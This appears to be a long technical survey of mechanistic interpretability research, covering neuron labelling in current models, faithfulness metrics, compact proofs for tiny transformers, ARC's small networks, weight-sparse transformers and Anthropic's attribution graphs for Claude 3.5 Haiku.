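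The weakness here is that deciding what counts as one job takes judgment, as it did in the survey of attention heads. Someone who sees only the end result could call "iy" and "do it yourself" either one job or two. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations are included, and offers it as a rough guide. A better test is whether a description lets someone predict what a neuron will do.

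### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata is a co-author, and both texts come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

They first checked whether weak activations matter. On every token, they deleted the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would lower the typical probability of the actual next token by about 6%. On average, then, the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, although deleting the weak ones could affect a particular prediction much more.

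Next they traced what drives each neuron and which later parts of the model use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, they had AI agents experiment on the neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
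- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. Putting these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, where 100% is the most that the researchers considered repairable.
- **Writing.** A model used the description to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

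The detection test is the easiest, because random text is unlikely to resemble what a specific neuron responds to, so even a vague description could do well. Passing the writing test is more impressive, since it requires knowing what the neuron responds to most. Simulation bears most directly on explaining outputs, because later layers receive the strength of a neuron's activation as well as whether it fired. Simulation also shows the largest shortfall, and it measures the damage from deleting only one neuron. If someone replaced thousands of neurons with predictions at once, the errors might add up.

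A third group studied how neurons affect the model's output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of one of the Gospels. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron promotes "John" in both cases, but its automatically generated description does not include the name.

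In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent things related to the fact. The knowledge is therefore readable but not contained in any single neuron.

### Objections

The October essay drew both excitement and criticism. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, includes comments from researchers who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda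 finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

The charge that it was a hunch had more force in October than after the November experiments, though those came partly from the same people. A more specific challenge followed at the end of that month. Using the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they need still goes up:

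| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs nearly eight times as many neurons for one token as GPT-2 small has in total.

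The post also qualifies the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. If that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent specialisation came from the router, because neurons look specialised when the router sends their expert only certain kinds of token. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this happens in Goodfire's model, or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

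### Why both percentages can be right

The 90% and 0.01% figures don't contradict each other, because they describe different things. The 90% is the share of neuron poles that someone can label, while Hilton's 0.01% concerns the model's workings as a whole. Those workings have no agreed unit, so the 0.01% is better read as a judgement of scale than as a measurement.

In the year task, for example, someone could correctly describe each of the ten most important neurons in MLP layer 10 by listing the start years that activate it and the end years it raises. None of these descriptions would contain the rule "later than the start year". That rule appears only when the neurons' contributions are added together, and to find it, the researchers had to know which neurons to add and how active each one was.

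Explaining a larger model means adding up the effects of far more neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to explain the choice between "is" and "are" in a model with 8 billion parameters. The Granite model of the same size needs about 170,000 to keep its overall predictions nearly intact. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because Arora and colleagues replaced the other neurons with averages from similar sentences, while the Granite study set them to zero. Ranking neurons by the strength of their activation may also keep some that hardly matter. Even so, much of the gap probably arises because explaining everything a model predicts takes more neurons than explaining one contrast.

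The connections between neurons also need explaining. Arora and colleagues traced them for the agreement task, starting with 1,000 neurons, and needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. Among 170,000 neurons there are about 14 billion possible pairs. Most pairs probably interact little, but an explanation has to establish which ones do. Someone who had labelled every neuron and explained a million pairs would have covered less than 0.01% of the pairs. This calculation shows how easily both percentages could be true, though Hilton arrived at the figure differently.

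A label also leaves out quantities that the output depends on. The label "adds John" gives the direction of a neuron's effect, but not how strongly the neuron fires on a particular prompt, or how much is added or cancelled by the other neurons and by the attention heads, which neuron labels don't cover at all.

Cammarata accepts part of this. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata acknowledges that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The essay's stronger point is that, if neurons are readable, researchers can start by studying how they combine in the model itself, without first training an imitation and then having to account for the imitation's errors. The 2026 results support this for newer models, but they do not show that GPT-2's neurons are equally readable, since its MLP layers have no gates.

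It is less clear whether labels help explain surprising outputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) notes that the field set out to explain unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour. An average over ordinary text is weak evidence for such cases, because a neuron's rare second mode hardly affects the average but could be the reason for one strange answer.

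Some evidence suggests that labels are useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by what activates them and what they write detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It also reports that comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with the original's helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into the fine-tuned model. For that purpose, the auditor only needs to know which neurons changed and roughly what they do.

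## How far a complete account has been carried in very small or simplified models

GPT-2 small has too many neurons and connections for anyone to account for all of them, even for one sentence. Some researchers have therefore studied networks with a few thousand parameters or fewer, and others have trained larger models to be simpler inside. A complete account is more realistic in these models, but researchers still have to decide what counts as complete.

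### Loss recovered and causal scrubbing

A common test replaces part of a model with its explanation and measures how much worse the predictions become. The usual measure is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. The loss recovered is then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

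Here L_model is the loss of the intact model. L_ablated is the loss after researchers replace the part's output with an average, and L_explained is the loss after they replace it with what the explanation predicts. An explanation scores 100% if it works as well as the real part and 0% if it works no better than the average. The 77% for copy suppression is a similar ratio, based on KL divergence.

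Many explanations only describe what a part of a model depends on, so they don't give values to substitute for its output. Causal scrubbing tests these explanations by replacing everything that they imply should not matter. Suppose someone proposes that an attention layer's output at the second "John" depends only on whether that name first appeared before or after "and". The researcher replaces that output with the layer's output from a random sentence that matches on this one point. Parts outside the explanation get their values from sentences picked without any restriction. If the explanation is right, these replacements don't hurt the model's performance, and any drop shows how much the explanation misses.

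Causal scrubbing is stricter than ablating the heads outside a circuit, because it also tests what the parts inside the circuit respond to. The name circuit scored far lower under causal scrubbing than under ablation.

### Whether 99% is the right bar

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 debate with colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt argued that an explanation of a large model should recover about 99% of the loss. Neel Nanda was unconvinced, and said that this standard would make the whole field look less promising.

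The argument for 99% starts from the fact that even a weak model predicts most text quite well. Suppose a strong model has a loss of 2.0, a weaker model has a loss of 2.1, and a baseline that uses only word frequencies has a loss of 7.0. An explanation of the strong model would then score as follows.

| Loss recovered | Resulting loss | Share of the strong model's lead over the weaker one that survives |
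|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.50 | none |
| 98% | 2.10 | none |
| 99% | 2.05 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 2.005 | 95% |

At 90%, the explanation predicts text worse than the weaker model does. It could reach that score by covering grammar and common phrases, without any of the knowledge specific to the strong model. It might include some of that knowledge, but we couldn't tell from the score. These losses are invented, but their spacing follows a rough estimate in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below 98% predicts text no better than GPT-3.5 does.

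Nanda called this a compelling point but objected that GPT-4's advantage probably isn't spread evenly over all text. It may come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, which researchers could study directly. Nanda also suspected that ablations themselves damage the model, for example by changing the scale that layer normalisation uses, so a good explanation could still score well below 99%. The other side saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation itself might be wrong.

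They did agree on an experiment that would help. Researchers would pick a task that small models cannot do, such as hard multiple-choice questions, and look for a small circuit that preserves 80% of a large model's lead over a small one. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, the other sceptic, expected this to fail. Wu and Barez later found circuits for single exam questions that come fairly close, preserving about 60% of a lead, but it is the correct answer's lead over the wrong options rather than a large model's lead over a weaker one. Everyone in the debate also accepted that a small circuit is not yet an explanation, because someone still has to work out what its parts do.

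Existing explanations fell far short of both standards. The participants estimated that replacing induction heads with code that only continues repeated phrases would recover 10 to 20% of the loss. In a comment on Greenblatt and colleagues, the researcher Rohin Shah added that nobody reaches 99% even for pieces of a model's behaviour while keeping the circuit reasonably small.

Even 99.9% may not be enough to explain one output, because the loss is an average over tokens. If the loss rises by 0.005, the explanation could be exact on 999 tokens and assign the thousandth a probability about 150 times too low.

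### Proofs about transformers that find the largest number

Ablation sets the unexplained parts of a model to their average values, and causal scrubbing sets them to random ones. A proof has to hold even for their worst possible values. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives proofs of this kind for 151 tiny transformers. Each model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP layers, no layer normalisation and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models are right 99.92% of the time.

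The researchers first worked out how the models do this. The head attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 adds about 1.24 to a number's attention score, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. A 50 therefore gets over 200,000 times as much attention as a 40. The head then copies whatever it attends to, which raises the logit of the largest number. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

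Most people would accept this as a full explanation. Gross and colleagues asked how much accuracy it could guarantee and how much computation that would take. There are 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can run the model on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of how the model works. It would be infeasible for GPT-2, because there are about 10^66 possible texts as long as the Mary sentence.

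Understanding shortens the proof by reducing the number of cases to check. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of several smaller numbers can do no more harm than repeating the most harmful one. If the model is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must be right on related lists with four. The proof then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power or worse. Proofs that grow more slowly than the cube also use the fact that attention depends on a number's size. They put all the numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst case for that group.

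| Proof | What it relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing about the mechanism | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Cubic | separate paths for attending, copying and direct effects | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | also groups the smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Quadratic attention | also simplifies the attention scores and bounds the error cheaply | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

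The last column counts the values that someone would still have to look up to know everything the model does, assuming that the explanation's structure is right. For brute force, that is one value for each of the 64 logits on each of the 16.8 million lists. (Operations and dimensions are rounded to powers of two.)

More understanding gives a much shorter proof but a weaker guarantee. The short proofs describe a slightly simplified model, and they have to assume the worst about how it differs from the real one. For example, the attention scores form a 64 by 64 table, with a row for each possible last number in the list and a column for each number the head could attend to. One simple pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The remainder is small, but no one has found any structure in it. Models whose scores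 were closer to the simple pattern got better guarantees from the same kind of proof, which suggests that the guarantee also measures how accurate an explanation is.

The table of scores is the product of four matrices. Multiplying them first and then simplifying the result leaves a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

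A simpler sum has the same problem. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, because most of them cancel, but someone who cannot show that they cancel has to allow for a total of 100. Each layer of a deep network adds errors like these to the ones it receives. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

The explanation "attend to the largest number and copy it" is correct and describes nearly everything these models do, but the guarantee is only about 70% when the proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. That is a problem for anyone who wants a complete account of a real language model. GPT-2 small has 144 heads where these models have one, and it also has MLP layers and normalisation, which these proofs don't cover.

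### AlgZoo and the 432-parameter model

Jacob Hilton, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models, has spent a long time studying some of the smallest. His *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

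ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of how well the model performs, deduced from the weights without running the model on examples. The standard doesn't depend on whether a person finds the explanation convincing. A practical test is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as one made by running the model on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

ARC uses a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. Each unlikely fact that the explanation relies on adds bits to a total. A fact with a one in two chance of being true adds 1 bit, and a fact with a one in 2,048 chance adds 11. Any surprise about the model's performance that remains after the explanation also adds to the total. The model counts as fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing its weights. An explanation with a higher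 total partly lists facts about the model that a better explanation would have derived.

The models that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a hidden state h:

$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\; W_{hh}\, h_t + W_{hi}\, x_t\right), \qquad \text{logits} = W_{oh}\, h_n$$

| List length | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of a model ARC built by hand | Understood? |
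|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | no |

With two numbers, the second largest is just the smaller one. The model has two logits, and the difference between them always has the form

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

where both coefficients are positive. Their values depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. The model is right whenever Δ has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that it is. The other two regions contain the line where the two numbers are equal, and there the coefficients match to about one part in 2,048. The model therefore goes wrong only in a thin sliver beside that line, which gives a predicted error rate of one in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and estimating it by sampling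 would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The explanation takes about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them takes 14, comparing the coefficients in four regions takes 4, and the two close matches take 11 each. Training probably had to select for those close matches, so ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly in line with the amount of optimisation involved and counts the model as fully understood.

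Checking every region works here because there are only six. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the same method would soon need more bits than the weights contain. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

The 432-parameter model needed a different approach, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable function and found five. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. The other three help track what the maximum would be with or without one of the most recent numbers. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron model that is right 99% of the time.

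But the handmade model does not explain the trained one. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to ones in the handmade model. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. Readers who took up the challenge have since described more of the network's behaviour and found a formula that closely reproduces the input to four of the neurons. This kind of description comes from watching the neurons, so it does not meet ARC's standard, which requires deducing the behaviour from the weights.

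ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough just to match random sampling on this model. Any large language model can easily do this model's task, so ARC argues that understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

Training, as well as size, can make a network hard to account for completely. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of networks with random, untrained weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which have about 330,000 weights, the method beat sampling across a wide range of computation, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth as much. It works because the activations in a random network stay close to a bell curve, so tracking the main deviations from that curve is enough. Training creates specific deviations that the method doesn't track, and ARC has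 not yet extended it to trained networks.

ARC's standard also concerns average performance over all inputs rather than the explanation of one output. An estimate could meet the standard without being readable to a person, and ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for this approach. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director bets that computers can find such explanations automatically, but puts the odds that this is tractable at less than 50–50.

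### Language models with most of their weights set to zero

Gross and colleagues chose tiny models, as did ARC, but OpenAI researchers trained larger models with very few connections. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes this last approach as interpretability by design.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

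They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible completions each. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight.

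One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print("hello`, the model should predict `")` rather than `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP layer computes two values. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
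2. At the last token, an attention head uses the first value to decide where to attend and copies the second. A positive result raises the score of `")`, and a negative result raises the score of `')`.

The quotation circuit has no unexplained parts, a clear improvement on the name circuit, whose MLP layers were left unexplained. It is sufficient for the task, since it works with everything else ablated, and necessary, since ablating it alone badly harms performance. The task uses nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the model. The other 32 may matter on other text, where some of the nodes respond to other things.

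A more complicated circuit tracks how deeply nested a list is, so that the model can choose between `]` and `]]`. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer list, so the circuit should mistake some long nested lists for flat ones. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, while one in 10 tokens gives 0.1. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Adding a code comment with unmatched brackets also made the model close a flat list as if it were nested.

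These predictions are better evidence than a faithfulness score, because they concern inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. But the account is less complete than the one for quotation marks. The six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers did not describe other components that have another 1,217.

Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

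They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect. The two models therefore represent some things in corresponding ways, but these two preliminary tests each covered a single feature and do not amount to an explanation of the dense model.

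Each task is also only a choice between two completions, so the quotation circuit doesn't show why the string should end at this point instead of continuing with another word. The models also contain a large dense table that adds a fixed score to every possible next token based on the current one. The table is easy to understand and affects the whole list of probabilities, but comparing two closing marks after the same token reveals little about its effect. Gao and colleagues also say that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

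### What the rest of the weights do

A small circuit for one task doesn't show that the rest of a sparse model is interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether it is by trying to explain single weights across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function that picks out such places. For example, the function might pick out words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

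They then tested the function on new text. If the weight is set to zero everywhere else, restoring it only where the function applies should repair most of the damage, while restoring it only where the function does not apply should repair very little. A weight passed if the function accounted for at least 75% of the effect in both tests and applied to no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, a function that applied everywhere would often pass.

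In the strictest version, which required reliable results on ten separate samples of text, 15% of the nonzero MLP weights passed in one of the OpenAI models. In another sparse model, trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense model trained on the same stories and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models. Sparse training therefore makes single weights much easier to describe, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no description that passes. Even a function that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

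*Sparse Transformer* (2026) comes closer to explaining one prediction, in a language model with a sparse set of neurons that was trained on natural language rather than code. Given a story in which a hungry character goes looking for something to do, the model predicts "eat". The researchers ranked the neurons by their effect on the probability of "eat" itself, rather than on a contrast between "eat" and another word. Reversing and amplifying the neuron for hunger made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and raised the probability of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder". For 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12. Each analysis still covers only one of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and the model was built to be easy to interpret.

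### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition aims for similar simplicity without training a new language model. It splits the weights of an existing one into a sum of pieces:

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

A search procedure looks for simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one output. A piece can involve many weights, so it may have a recognisable function even when none of those weights does. The low scores for dense models suggest that this is true of them.

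Lucius Bushnaq, who helped develop two versions of the method in 2025, had earlier given a reason, in a comment on Greenblatt and colleagues, to study weights instead of activations. A model that draws animals might have a first half that turns a request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and a second half that draws from those numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might find a feature for "giraffe", because giraffes form a cluster in the data. But nothing in the second half uses the concept of a giraffe, so that label would misdescribe the computation even though it correctly describes the data.

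Other commenters thought this was less of a problem for language models. The user nostalgebraist pointed out that a language model handles a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time, so most of its internal variables are inactive on any given text. Sam Marks reported an experiment on Pythia-70m that is also evidence against the strongest version of the worry. Autoencoders trained on the real model produced much better features than autoencoders trained on a copy with random weights, whose features mostly matched single tokens or no pattern at all. If the features came only from the data, the two sets should have looked alike.

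Decomposing the weights avoids Bushnaq's problem but has a similar one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the pieces may reflect the method's bias toward simple, rarely used pieces rather than how the model computes. They prefer sparse models for now because their weights are already simple enough to study directly. They hope to test weights the same way in frontier language models once someone finds a way to split a dense model into readable pieces.

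## Tracing one prompt through a production model

Anthropic's researchers make an existing model readable by training a replacement model and studying that, rather than by splitting up the original model's weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

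An attribution graph traces the steps that led the model from a single prompt to one particular next token. It is a diagram showing which features influenced other features and which influenced the output.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Kissane and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, rebuilds a vector x from a few features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the general form, which in the notation of the earlier formulas is

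$$a_i = \phi\left(x \cdot w^{\text{enc}}_i + b_i\right), \qquad \text{SAE}(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\, w^{\text{dec}}_i \approx x$$

Each feature i works like a neuron in an MLP layer, with its own input pattern and output vector. The function φ sets weak matches to zero, and the result a is the feature's activation.

A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output:

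$$\text{TC}(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\, w^{\text{dec}}_i \approx \text{MLP}(x)$$

A transcoder has far more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active on any one token. It is better suited to tracing steps than a sparse autoencoder because it replaces the layer's computation, while a sparse autoencoder describes a vector that the model has already computed.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the original model performs.

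Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\sum_{l} \left\| \text{TC}^{l} - \text{MLP}^{l} \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \|w^{\text{dec}}_i\|\, a_i\right)$$

The first term penalises errors in each layer's output, and the second penalises active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second term roughly counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy.

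### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which by itself is a rough substitute for the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a test set. The test set was harder than ordinary text because it excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence.

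To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. They run the original model on the prompt and record how far the transcoder misses at each layer and position:

$$e = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$$

They add these errors back as fixed vectors. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same probabilities as the original on this prompt, but this match isn't evidence for the explanation, because the uninterpretable errors supply whatever the features miss. The graph does not show where an error came from.

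The researchers also hold the attention weights, and the divisors in layer normalisation, at the values they had in the original run. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, and the influence of feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a is the activation of s, and w is the sum over all the routes from the output of s to the input of t, through the residual stream and the attention heads. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The contributions from all the earlier features, tokens and errors add up to the whole input, and the same calculation works for the logit of "Austin".

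Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the size of each influence, ignore its sign, and rescale so that the influences on each node sum to one. If A′ is the resulting table, the total influence of each node on every other along all paths is

$$B = A' + A'^2 + A'^3 + \dots = (I - A')^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct connections, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. If "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 40% of the input to the logit, that path has a strength of 0.2. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

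The table shows this for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens in the graph, with each node weighted by its importance. The rest comes from errors or from nodes that the researchers pruned.

| Influence kept when pruning | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
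| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, a person has 55 nodes to read, and 30% of the input to those nodes is unexplained. Such percentages are shares of influence, not probability. The calculation ignores signs, so a feature that lowers the score of "Austin" counts the same as one that raises it.

The researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups called supernodes. In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers group the three together. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Some groups include features with unrelated meanings, such as one in a "Michael Jordan" group that responds more strongly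 to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player.

Finally, they test the graph on the original model by suppressing or activating a group of features and checking whether later features and the output change as predicted. Tests of one feature's direct influence on the next are weaker than they look, because the intervention uses the same weights and fixed attention as the graph, so the influence is almost certain to show up. Indirect effects and changes in the output are more informative. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They also usually chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best.

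### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. A language model could do the same, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas group and the capital group both activate features that promote "Austin", and both also raise its logit directly. The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut.

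When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened, the group that promotes capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model gave words that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. Suppressing the Texas features in the original prompt and activating the California ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

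The Sacramento result is the most convincing, because changing only the supposed middle step produced the answer that the two-step account predicts. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to Sacramento. Arora and colleagues later found a similar middle step in the neurons of a different model, without training a replacement model. Neither result shows how much of the score for "Austin" comes from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut.

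Graphs can also help explain why a model produces a particular kind of word, which the name circuit left out. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", giving that word a probability of 65%. One path starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general, including football, which helps explain why the model names a sport at all. The other starts at the player's name, raises "basketball" and lowers "football", which explains why the model names this sport. For the Mary sentence, the ablation method cancelled the effects that would help explain why the model produces a name at all.

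The graph still doesn't explain why the probability is 65% rather than 50% or 90%. That depends on the exact scores of all the competing words and on parts of the model that lower the top answer's score. In the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that is active just before "Austin" and lowers its score, much as head 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary" in GPT-2 small. They often see such features and suspect, but are not sure, that the features adjust the model's confidence.

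### How the model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can analyze addition more exactly because they can run every case. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how active each feature was on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then built a graph for "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95.

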